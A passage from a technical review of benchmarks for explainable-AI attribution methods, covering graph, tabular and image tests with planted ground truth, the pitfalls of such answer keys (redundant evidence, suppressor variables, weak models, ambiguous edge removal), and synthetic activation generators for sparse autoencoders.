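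Three of the eight explainers scored below random choice on SG-Base with the GIN, but all eight scored above it with the GCN, mainly because the random score fell from 0.148 to 0.075. A random choice of nodes doesn't depend on the network, so this drop is hard to explain, and it makes it unclear whether the three methods do worse than chance.

The explainers also scored poorly on other parts of the graph. The best explainer scored 0.306 at identifying the informative node features, compared with 0.281 for random choice. For edges, SubgraphX scored 0.271, compared with 0.135 for random choice.

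Agarwal and colleagues report that explainers fail when the correct explanation is large. They based this on unfaithfulness, which doesn't involve the mask. It is

1 − exp(−KL),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the GNN's predicted probabilities change when it receives only the selected part of the graph. A value of 0 means no change. On graphs with house motifs, the average over the eight explainers was 0.75, and with triangles it was about 60% lower.

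The 25% limit on the selection may account for some of this gap. A triangle makes up 3 of the 12 nodes in an average subgraph, so the selection can include all of it. A house makes up 5 of 11, so the selection must leave out almost half of the house nodes. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because SG-Base has the same house motifs and its unfaithfulness scores in the main results average about 0.48 with the GIN.

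*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared explainers on BA-Shapes and similar motif datasets and on ten real graphs. On the motif datasets, personalised PageRank was the most accurate method. It scores edges, without using the GNN, by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the classified node would cross them. It probably does well because the motif surrounds that node, so nearby edges are usually the right ones. Saliency, a gradient method, was among the least accurate.

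The real graphs have no masks, so Amara and colleagues scored explanations by their effect on predictions. They measured how often the prediction changes when the explanation is removed and how often it stays the same when only the explanation is left, then took the harmonic mean of the two. Saliency scored best on the real graphs. On the motif datasets, PageRank was best by this score as well as against the masks, so the change of score doesn't explain why the ranking changed.

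### Tabular data

In tabular data, the correct answer can be a number for each column instead of a mask. Many attribution methods try to approximate the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. A column's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that column becomes known, over every order in which the columns could become known. Calculating it requires the expected output for every subset of known columns. With 11 columns there are 2,048 subsets, and a real dataset rarely has enough rows to estimate the expected output well for all of them.

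*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem with XAI-Bench, a set of data generators with known distributions. In the main one, the columns follow a joint normal distribution where each column has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. If column 2 has the value x₂, column 1 has mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ², so the expectations can be computed without estimating the distribution from data.

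Suppose a model returns x₂ and ignores x₁, the correlation between them is 0.5, and both have the value 2. The expected output is 0 if neither is known, 1 if only x₁ is known, and 2 once x₂ is known. Each column adds 1 if x₁ comes first, but if x₂ comes first, it adds 2 and x₁ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so x₁ gets a quarter of the credit even though the model ignores it.

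If the calculation treats the columns as independent, the values are 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues provide both versions and recommend the independent one for explaining a model and the other for explaining the data. Chen and colleagues described the same choice between model and data.

Each method's score was the correlation between its attributions and the true Shapley values. One test used a neural network and data with nonlinear effects (ρ = 0.5). Two others used decision trees trained on synthetic data that copied the correlations between columns in real datasets about wine quality and forest fires.

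| Method | Nonlinear data | Imitated wine data | Imitated fire data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | not reported |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.779 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.804 |
| L2X | −0.014 | −0.108 | 0.031 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | −0.064 | 0.105 |
| Random weights | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

SHAP approximates Shapley values by assuming that columns are independent, while SHAPR allows for correlation. As expected, SHAPR comes closest on correlated data. LIME, which fits a simpler model around a single input, ranks third on the first two datasets.

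The ranking of methods is fairly stable across datasets but not across metrics. Remove-and-retrain deletes the columns that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much performance drops. On the wine data, MAPLE scored highest on this test at 0.818, while SHAPR scored 0.549, below random weights at 0.698. On the nonlinear data, breakDown had the worst Shapley score but the best score for monotonicity, which checks whether columns with higher attributions have larger effects as they are added one by one. That lead means little because all the methods scored between 0.517 and 0.562 on monotonicity, and random weights scored 0.525.

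Correlation between columns made attribution harder. Liu and colleagues scored methods on faithfulness, which compares each column's attribution with the change in the model's expected output when only that column is unknown. On linear data with independent columns, most methods scored above 0.9. When the columns were almost perfectly correlated (ρ = 0.99), LIME's score fell by as much as 90%.

### Images

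CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, consists of questions about computer-drawn scenes. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten objects, such as cubes and spheres, on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the mask is the set of pixels that show this sphere. Different questions about the same image have different masks, so a method can't score well just by marking everything that stands out.

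The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. The table shows the average scores on these correct answers, first for the object each question asks about and then for a mask of all the objects.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
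| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP works backwards from the prediction through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one. Both methods put almost all their attribution on objects, but Integrated Gradients put 26% of it on the wrong objects, compared with 11% for LRP.

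Grad-CAM computes a coarse map at the last convolutional layer and then enlarges it, which probably explains much of its low score. Its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for objects that cover more than 1,000 pixels.

These are best-case figures, since Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the same questions and masks they used for scoring. Someone explaining a real network has no masks to tune with. The settings mattered a great deal. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as the baseline image but only 0.27 with a black one, which the method's inventors had chosen. Samek is also one of the inventors of LRP, the winning method.

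The results differ from those of an earlier test that scrambled a network's weights and checked whether the maps changed. Grad-CAM passed that test and Guided Backpropagation failed it. Arras and colleagues suspect that such tests are too far removed from the actual prediction. But the two results are compatible, because a map can highlight the right region without depending much on the weights.

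XAI-TRIS tests this possibility by including methods that ignore the network altogether. Its images have 64 by 64 pixels and contain a T-shaped or L-shaped figure made of four blocks, on a background of noise or a photograph. Clark and colleagues designed four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right, and the generator adds it to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and positions are the same, but the generator multiplies the background by the shape.
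- **Moving shapes:** a T or an L appears anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background. The label depends on whether they match, so neither shape is informative alone.

For each task, they trained networks to at least 80% accuracy and applied sixteen attribution methods. They compared the resulting maps with random values, the image itself, and the output of two standard edge-detection filters. On the moving-shapes and XOR tasks with a blurred background, one of the filters, the Laplace, beat nearly all the attribution methods. Edge filters have an advantage there because the shape has the only sharp edges in the picture. But the Laplace filter doesn't use the network, so a method that scores lower provides no evidence that its map explains the network's prediction.

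No method was best on every task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which learn the typical pattern behind a signal, did well on the linear task and best on XOR, where the shapes stay in place. They did worse when the shapes moved. Scores also depended on the type of network. On moving shapes with a blurred background, a convolutional network reached 100% accuracy and a fully connected one 99.5%, but the attribution maps for the two networks differed widely in quality.

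Blurring the noise, which makes neighbouring pixels similar, lowered the scores in most cases. Clark and colleagues attribute this to background pixels that carry no information about the label on their own but help the network remove noise from the shape. Whether a method should mark such pixels is open to dispute.

### Planted cues in real images

Photographs are more complex than generated pictures, and a network may classify them by their original content even when a planted watermark always accompanies one label. Zhou and colleagues therefore first reassign the labels to weaken their link to the content, then add a cue that predicts the new label. For example, if two equally common labels are assigned by coin toss, a network that ignores the watermark can get only about half of new images right, so high accuracy is evidence that it uses the watermark.

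The mask follows from the editing. It contains every pixel that the edit changed:

mask = {i : edited xᵢ ≠ original xᵢ}.

This gives an exact answer for a natural image without marking it by hand. It works only for edits that change a small part of the image, because changing the overall brightness would put every pixel in the mask.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these benchmarks to test new methods. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses XAI-TRIS and brain scans with artificial lesions. It tunes each method on a separate part of the data before the final test, which avoids the advantage that tuning gave methods in CLEVR-XAI.

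In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used planted evidence to test the scores that people use to evaluate attribution maps when they have no ground-truth mask. They placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded picture-book scenes, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, and trained four networks to about 99% accuracy. They then applied ten attribution methods and checked how well each mask-free score agreed with the similarity between the attribution map and the mask.

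Average Drop, a widely used score, agreed least with the masks. It measures how much confidence the network loses when the map dims the unimportant parts of the image, so a map that marks every pixel as fully important gets a perfect score. In a separate test on photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well as real attribution maps. The paper's own score, ARCC, agreed best with the masks. It combines a test that alters pixels in order of importance with measures of how compact and how stable the map is.

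These newer results also show the dependence on the network that Clark and colleagues found. On photographs, DeepLift had the best ARCC score of the ten unmodified methods for VGG11, an older convolutional network, at 0.54, but it scored only 0.07 for Swin-Tiny, a transformer. These photographs have no masks, so the scores are less direct evidence than those from planted shapes.

### Do the rankings agree?

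The ranking of methods is often stable within a single benchmark. In CLEVR-XAI, it hardly changed when Arras and colleagues tested the methods on 100,000 questions that were more complex and involved several objects. In XAI-Bench, SHAP ranked above LIME on the Shapley scores for all three datasets.

The ranking of methods can change a great deal between benchmarks. CLEVR-XAI and GraphXAI have four methods in common. On CLEVR-XAI, the order from best to worst was Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Gradient and Grad-CAM. In GraphXAI, Grad-CAM came first and Integrated Gradients last, both on SG-Base with the GIN and on benzene rings, while Guided Backpropagation again scored at least as well as Gradient. This is probably partly because a GNN keeps a separate vector for every node up to its last layer, so Grad-CAM doesn't lose resolution on a graph the way it does on an image. Tuning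 may also have contributed. Arras and colleagues searched for the best baseline for Integrated Gradients on CLEVR-XAI, while Agarwal and colleagues used the recommended settings for GraphXAI. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would have ranked third of the four on CLEVR-XAI.

The effect of correlated inputs is more consistent across benchmarks than any ranking of methods. Attributions became less accurate when columns were correlated in XAI-Bench and, in most cases, when neighbouring pixels were correlated in XAI-TRIS, even though the two benchmarks use different data, networks and scores. Real photographs and tables contain many such correlations, so scores on independent inputs probably overstate how accurate attributions would be on them.

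## Does the trained model rely on the planted evidence?

A network can get every label right while using none of the planted evidence, or only part of it, like the one that recognised squares by their corners. An attribution map that describes such a network accurately will get a low score on the benchmark.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this objection to the motif datasets for graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the pitfalls they described. The motif may contain redundant evidence, the network may treat one class as its default answer, or it may have learned the task badly. A trivial rule such as Personalised PageRank, which did so well on the motif datasets, may also find the motif without using the network.

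### Redundant evidence

In BA-Shapes, the graph with 80 planted houses, the ground-truth explanation for a node in a house is the whole house, including all six edges. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* tested whether a trained network needs all of it. The paper gave a three-layer GNN only part of the graph around a node and recorded the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is low when the prediction is confident.

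| Part of the graph kept | Top nodes | Middle nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Everything within the network's reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Only the node itself | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the house makes the network hardly more confident than the node alone does. For middle nodes, the house does slightly worse than the full surroundings. For middle nodes on the left side of a house, the whole house led to the correct label in nearly all cases, but so did two smaller pieces, the square without the roof and the triangle without the walls, with similarly low entropy.

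This shows that the triangle is enough for the network, although the network may still use the rest of the house when it is there. If it does rely on the triangle alone, a perfectly accurate explanation contains only three of the six edges in the answer key. When allowed six edges, GNNExplainer found on average 51% of the house for middle nodes. Some of the edges it missed may be ones the network doesn't need.

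Some of the mismatch between GNNExplainer's selections and the answer key is probably GNNExplainer's error, though. When the network received only the edges that GNNExplainer had selected, its predicted label changed for 19% of nodes in BA-Shapes and 66% of the top nodes. In those cases, the selection left out something that the network's original prediction depended on, whatever the answer key contains.

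The paper's remedy is to search for the key after training. For each type of node, the tester tries several subgraphs and keeps the one that gives the correct prediction with the lowest entropy. The result applies to one trained network, so the tester has to repeat the search for each new network. The result also depends on the network's output for isolated fragments, which were not in its training data.

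### A different rule with the same labels

A network can also ignore the motif. In BA-2Motifs, all graphs have 25 nodes, but a house has one more edge than a cycle. Graphs with a cycle have 25 edges and an average degree of 2, while graphs with a house have 26 edges and an average degree of 2.08. A network can therefore get every label right from the average degree.

In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found that the average degree also separates the classes perfectly in two similar datasets. They trained three types of network, and all three reached 100% accuracy on new graphs. GIN and GC are ordinary GNNs with trained layers, while GESN passes messages between nodes with fixed random weights.

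They then scored explanations against two answer keys: the planted motif, and the nodes with more than three edges, because these nodes raise the average degree. The table shows the AUC for CAM, which splits the network's final score into one contribution per node. BA2grid contains graphs with and without a planted 3-by-3 grid.

| Dataset | Network | Motif key | Degree key |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GESN | 0.769 | 1.000 |
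| BA-2Motifs | GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| BA-2Motifs | GC | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.806 | 1.000 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| BA2grid | GC | 1.000 | 0.731 |

A tester who had only the motif key would conclude that CAM works rather badly on GESN, but CAM scores perfectly there against the degree key. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned to use the degree and that the other two networks learned to recognise the motifs. A fourth dataset, in which the label depends on the colour of a house and the average degree doesn't separate the classes, supports this reading. CAM scored at least 0.99 against its planted key for all three networks.

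The evidence is less clear for GC on BA-2Motifs, where CAM fits the degree key better than the motif key. Using an explainer to decide which answer key is right is also somewhat circular, because the same explanations can't then be used to test the explainer. A generator could provide more direct evidence by planting a cycle and adding one edge elsewhere in the graph. The average degree would then indicate a house while the motif would still be a cycle, so the network's prediction would show which rule it follows.

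### Default answers and negative evidence

Suppose a network trained on BA-2Motifs has a bias term, a constant added to its output, that makes it predict "cycle" unless it detects the extra edge of a house. When it correctly predicts "cycle", no edge in the cycle is responsible. The answer key still marks the whole cycle, but an explainer can't recover evidence that the network didn't use.

To avoid such problems, Faber and colleagues designed three tests, named infection, community and saturation in their code. According to Chaszczewicz, none of the explainers they compared did well on all three. Gradient methods had mixed results, while two explainers made specifically for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, did badly.

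*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) reran two of these tests. In the infection test, the evidence is the path from the nearest infected node. The paper kept only nodes with a single shortest path, so that there was one correct answer, and left out nodes at a distance of five or more, which have no path to mark. A four-layer network learned the task perfectly. The paper's method for tracing the most influential path through the network recovered 99.07% of the planted paths, compared with 91.12% for an older approximation. The method uses the network's own gradients, so such a close match is also good evidence that the network follows the planted paths.

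The saturation test examines negative evidence, or evidence against the prediction. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. A one-layer network without a bias term predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. If a node has three red neighbours, two blue ones and four grey ones, the network can subtract two from three and predict red. The edges to red neighbours then support the prediction, the edges to blue ones count against it and the edges to grey ones have no effect.

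GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and looks for weights that preserve the prediction. It keeps the red edges and gives the blue and grey ones weights near zero, so the user can't tell opposing evidence from irrelevant evidence. He, Rafiey and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer linear network, this follows from GNNExplainer's objective. To separate the two kinds of evidence, they ran the explainer again with "blue" as the target and took the difference between the two results. This difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the edge gradients, which recover the correct answer here.

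Even in this simple task, the correct answer depends on the trained network. In a version with three colours, the gradients no longer marked edges to other colours as negative. A network with a separate output for each colour can compute its score for "red" from red neighbours alone. A blue neighbour then raises the score for "blue" without lowering the score for "red".

### Weak models

A low score is also hard to interpret if the network never learned the task. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) uses a generator that plants two houses in each graph and labels the graph by whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold. The ground-truth mask contains both houses and the shortest path between them. GINs with two layers had an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 1.00 for those with five.

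In a two-layer network, information travels at most two steps along the edges, so the network can't follow a long path from one house to the other. The mask is the same for both depths, so an explainer that marked the full path in the two-layer network would score well for describing a computation the network probably doesn't perform.

Testers can avoid this problem by using only accurate networks. That doesn't solve the others, since all the networks Fontanesi and colleagues compared were perfectly accurate.

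### Suppressor variables

In the cases so far, the network could do without some or all of the planted evidence. A network can also need an input that has no relation to the label, which statisticians call a suppressor variable.

Imagine two microphones. The first records a voice z together with a background hum d, and the second records only the hum:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The task is to predict z. Let z and d be independent standard normal variables. The second recording, x₂, is uncorrelated with the voice, z, because Cov(x₂, z) = Cov(d, z) = 0. Knowing x₂ alone doesn't help predict z.

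Now consider a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Substituting the two recordings gives

f = w₁z + (w₁ + w₂)d.

For f to equal z in every case, w₁ must be 1 and w₁ + w₂ must be 0, so w₂ must be −1. The only exact linear predictor is therefore f = x₁ − x₂, which uses both recordings equally. Without x₂, the best prediction is x₁/2, which explains half of the variance in z.

If the ground truth of the data means association with the label, it contains only x₁, so its answer key is (1, 0). The ground truth of the model contains both inputs, with weights of equal size, so its key is (0.5, 0.5). The table compares two attribution maps with these keys, using the similarity score of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. For a map and a key that each sum to 1, the score takes the smaller of the two values for each input and adds up the results.

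| Map | Score against the data key | Score against the model key |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs equally, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only the first input, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

Each map gets a perfect score by one standard and only half by the other, even though the network and the maps are the same in both columns.

*On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) argues against reading a linear model's weights as showing where a signal comes from. A model that decodes brain activity may give a large weight to a sensor that records only noise, and a neuroscientist who took that weight as the location of the activity would be wrong. The paper proposes converting the weights into a pattern that reflects how each input varies with the model's output. In the microphone example, the covariances are Cov(x₁, f) = 1 and Cov(x₂, f) = 0, so the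 pattern is (1, 0), with zero for the suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues (2022) turned this into a benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*. They count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and they found that most of the explanation methods they tested also credited suppressors. This matters in practice because a doctor who sees a highlighted region in a scan will probably assume that it is related to the disease.

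But someone who wants to understand how the model behaves needs to know about x₂. If the second microphone fails and records silence, the prediction becomes z + d instead of z. An engineer who removed that microphone because an attribution map gave it no importance would make the model much worse. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise hold that an explanation should describe what drives the prediction, even if the model relies on something undesirable.

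Chen and colleagues, as described earlier, argued that the choice between model and data depends on the purpose. They were comparing two ways of computing Shapley values, both of which give the suppressor, x₂, a nonzero value. Take z = 1 and d = 3, so that x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the model correctly returns 1. Treating the inputs as independent gives Shapley values of 4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. If the calculation accounts for their correlation, the expected output is 0 when neither input is known, 2 when only x₁ is known, 0 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can become known gives 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

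The suppressor gets less credit in the second calculation, but still some, because x₂ provides information about z once x₁ is known. x₂ shows how much of x₁ is hum. "True to the data" can therefore mean that an input is informative alone or together with the others. A mask that marks only x₁ is based on the first meaning, and a designer who uses such a mask should say so.

Clark and colleagues say the background pixels that lowered scores in XAI-TRIS are also suppressors. The mask covers only the shape, so a map that accurately marked these pixels would score lower.

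### Can a generator rule out the alternatives?

Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues had described. In its graphs, a node's label depends on how many house-shaped groups of nodes are next to it. Where a dataset has several valid explanations, they score a proposed explanation against the one it matches best. For instance, in a dataset of molecules that can cause mutations, a carbon ring with either of two chemical groups counts as a valid explanation.

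Keeping the best match helps only with alternatives that the designer has listed. In BA-2Motifs, the average degree perfectly predicted the class from the start, but the answer key didn't include it. A map can also score well under this rule by matching a valid explanation that the network doesn't use.

ShapeGGen itself allows unplanned solutions. Each node in the standard dataset has four informative features that also help to predict its label, so a network could rely partly on these and less on the houses. Nodes next to two houses probably also tend to have more neighbours than nodes next to one, which would make a node's degree a further clue. The masks mark both the houses and the informative features, whichever of them the network has learned to use. A tester could shuffle the features between nodes and measure how far the trained network's accuracy falls, but the generator can't provide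 this check in advance.

### Networks built by hand

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of their colour-counting network themselves, so they knew which rule it followed without having to infer what it had learned in training. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023) also derives its ground truth from a constructed image network, and scores positive and negative contributions separately. However, good results on constructed networks may not carry over to trained ones.

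Some researchers go further and replace the network with a set of written rules. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this works only for black-box explainers, which rely only on how the model's output changes with its input. A set of rules has no gradients or layers, so researchers can't use it to test the many methods that need them.

Complete knowledge of the model still doesn't settle how much credit each input deserves. Suppose a model returns 1 if motif A or motif B is present and 0 otherwise, and a graph contains both. There are at least three reasonable answers:

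| Definition of importance | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when the motif is removed from the graph | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output when the motif is added to an empty graph | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three definitions describe the same model correctly. The designer of an answer key has to choose one, and an explainer that follows another will lose points.

### Answer keys from interventions

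A tester can train a network normally, instead of setting its weights, and then find out by experiment what it relies on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds by Hesse and colleagues (2023). Each bird has six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, and their combination determines its class. To measure how important the wings are, the tester redraws the bird without them and records how much the network's score for the bird's class falls.

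Removing part of an ordinary photograph leaves a hole, and the network may react to the hole instead of the missing part. FunnyBirds avoids this by drawing the background that the wings had covered. Its training images also include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to black silhouettes, time series and tables. They made each time series by tracing the outline of a bird and recording each point's distance from the centre as a curve. To remove a part, they deleted it from the picture and computed a new curve around the same centre. The time-series classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.63. The answer key is still valid, because the interventions measure what the network responds to, whether its answers are right or wrong.

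This approach removes much of the ambiguity about weak models and unplanned rules, but redundancy remains a problem. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. A tester could remove every combination of six parts, since there are only 64, but could not do the same for the thousands of pixels in an image. The key also gives every pixel of a part the same importance, so a map that marks only the tip of the wing loses points even if the network uses only the tip.

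The size of the intervention matters as well. In the test on tables, each of three columns takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the label is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

The answer key defines a column's importance as the change in the network's output when the column's value drops by one step. The Gradient method scored 0.980 for similarity to this key, while LORE, a rule-based method, came second with 0.784 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.642. But a gradient is by definition the response to a very small change, so the key measures almost exactly what the Gradient method computes. Integrated Gradients instead explains the difference between the actual output and the output when all columns are zero.

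These two questions can have very different answers. Suppose x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.2 in the sum above. Compared with a value of zero, x₁ adds 0.5 and x₂ adds 0.077, so x₁ accounts for 87% of their total. If each drops by one step instead, the term for x₁ falls by only about 0.00006, because the sine curve is almost flat near its peak. The term for x₂ falls by about 0.0037, which is 98% of the combined decrease. The Gradient method's large lead is therefore probably due in part to how the key defines importance.

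Suppressors show that the result also depends on which variable we change. Changing x₂ directly changes the prediction x₁ − x₂, so x₂ looks important. If we instead change the hum d in the generator and regenerate both recordings, both inputs shift by the same amount, the prediction stays the same, and the hum looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because x₂ is an input to the model and d is a hidden variable in the process that generated the inputs.

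### Scores without a planted answer

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) prefer to evaluate explanations without planted answers. In *Measuring What Matters*, they argue that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour, and that a trained model may have learned patterns other than the ones its designer intended. Their scores also work on private company data for which no correct explanation exists.

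One of these scores, pertinence, compares removing edges in the order of their attribution with removing them in several random orders. It is the share of removal steps at which the model's output is lower with the explainer's order than with a random one. Another score, stability, measures whether an explainer gives the same result when it runs twice on the same input. In a study of eight explainers with about two million explanations, Nerini and colleagues found that several widely used methods were very stable but had low pertinence. High stability doesn't show that an explanation reflects the network, because a method that ignores the network and always marks the same edges would be perfectly stable.

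Scores of this kind are fidelity scores, which measure how the output changes when the tester removes the explanation or keeps only the explanation. Faber and colleagues objected to them and recommended planted answers instead. According to Chaszczewicz, one of their reasons was that when either of two motifs is enough for the prediction, removing only one has no effect. Pertinence handles this case better than a single removal because the removal continues until the prediction changes. An explainer that ranks both motifs at the top will usually do better than a random order.

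Their other reason, which is harder to avoid, is that a graph with missing edges may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. Some evaluations retrain the network on such graphs to make them familiar, but they then test a different network from the one that was explained.

Di Mauro and colleagues showed that "removing an edge" doesn't even have a single meaning. In many GNNs, a node takes an average of its neighbours' messages. Suppose a node has three neighbours, each of which sends the value 3, so that each message has a weight of 1/3 and the average is 3. There are two ways to remove two of the edges:

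- **Structural deletion** takes the edges out of the graph and recalculates the weights. The remaining message now has a weight of 1, and the node still receives 3.
- **Message suppression** sets the two messages to zero and keeps the weights as they were. The remaining message still has a weight of 1/3, and the node receives 1.

The two edges had no effect on the node when measured by the first method, but supplied two thirds of its input when measured by the second. The methods agree in a GIN, which adds up the messages without weights that depend on the other edges. They can disagree in a GCN, whose weights depend on the nodes' degrees, and in a GATv2, whose weights depend on attention, which divides a fixed total weight among the neighbours.

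The choice between the two meanings of removal affects the explainer as well as the evaluation, because explainers such as Integrated Gradients also weaken edges while computing their scores. Di Mauro and colleagues built one version of Integrated Gradients on each meaning and scored both versions in both ways. As expected, the two ways of scoring gave the same results for GIN, apart from rounding errors. For the other two types of network, they compared the versions on 11 combinations of dataset and network. In nine of these, each version scored higher when the evaluation used the same kind of removal as the explainer.

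This doesn't always hold. On the task with two houses at varying distances, the version built on message suppression scored higher under both evaluations. With GNNExplainer, each version scored higher under its own evaluation in only four of the 11 combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often gave quite different rankings.

A common software implementation of GNNExplainer weakens messages after the network has calculated the weights, which corresponds to message suppression. When Di Mauro and colleagues kept GNNExplainer's rankings fixed and changed only the kind of removal used in the evaluation, the fidelity score changed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. They don't regard either kind of removal as the correct one. Structural deletion suits asking what would happen if, for example, two people had never met, while message suppression suits asking which signals the network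 used, given that they did meet.

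## How are artificial activations with known features made?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only activations, and its training works the same way whether they come from a language model or a random number generator. A designer can therefore leave out the network and sample activations directly from a distribution whose hidden variables are the features. By contrast, an attribution method needs a network to explain, so a tester who plants evidence in the input also has to find out whether and how the network used it.

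### The simple model

The starting point comes from dictionary learning, an older field that tries to recover a set of directions from data in which only a few of them appear at a time. Its usual model for test data, the Bernoulli–Gaussian model, is the same sum of directions as in the linear representation hypothesis, here with N features, D dimensions and a constant vector b:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N + b.

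Every direction wᵢ has length one. To make a random direction, the generator draws a vector of D numbers from a normal distribution and divides it by its length. The directions stay the same for all samples. In each sample, feature i is active with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. If it is active, the generator draws its strength fᵢ from a normal distribution. Otherwise, fᵢ is zero.

Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the guide to a software library for such experiments, begins with 16 features in 32 dimensions. Each feature fires 25% of the time, so four are active at once on average. Because there are fewer features than dimensions, the features' directions can all be at right angles to each other, so there is no superposition. An SAE for a model this small trains in under a minute on an ordinary processor.

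Small models are good for isolating a single effect. But as *SynthSAEBench* points out, toy experiments typically had fewer than ten features, and their firing was often fully independent. Researchers who studied features that depend on each other built their own generators, so SAE designs were hard to compare across papers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published SynthSAEBench in February 2026 as a common generator with thousands of features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies.

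### What the designer fixes in advance

SynthSAEBench also starts with random directions. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√D, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions. With thousands of features, some pairs overlap more than that by chance, so the generator can push the directions apart by minimising

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs i ≠ j,

plus a penalty that keeps every length close to one. To measure superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take each feature's largest overlap with any other feature and average these values. Pushing the directions apart lowered this average by only 10 to 20%. Even with 262,144 features in 4,096 dimensions, it stayed below 0.08.

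The designer then arranges some features in trees to imitate nested categories, such as poodle, dog and animal. A child feature can fire only when its parent does. The designer can also make siblings mutually exclusive, so at most one fires in any sample.

Both rules cancel some firings, so features in trees would fire less often than the designer specified. To compensate, the generator raises the rate at which it initially draws each child. For a child i with parent P, the corrected rate is

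pᵢ × (1/p_P) × (1 + Σ pⱼ/p_P),

with a maximum of 1. The sum runs over the child's exclusive siblings j. The factor 1/p_P makes up for the samples in which the parent is inactive. The last factor makes up for firings lost to siblings, since the sum is the number of siblings expected to fire at the same time.

Suppose there are five features. "Animal" should fire in 40% of samples, and its mutually exclusive children "dog" and "bird" in 10% each. "Poodle", a child of "dog", should fire in 2%, and "French", which belongs to no tree, in 10%. The corrected rate for "dog" is 0.1 × 2.5 × 1.25 = 0.3125.

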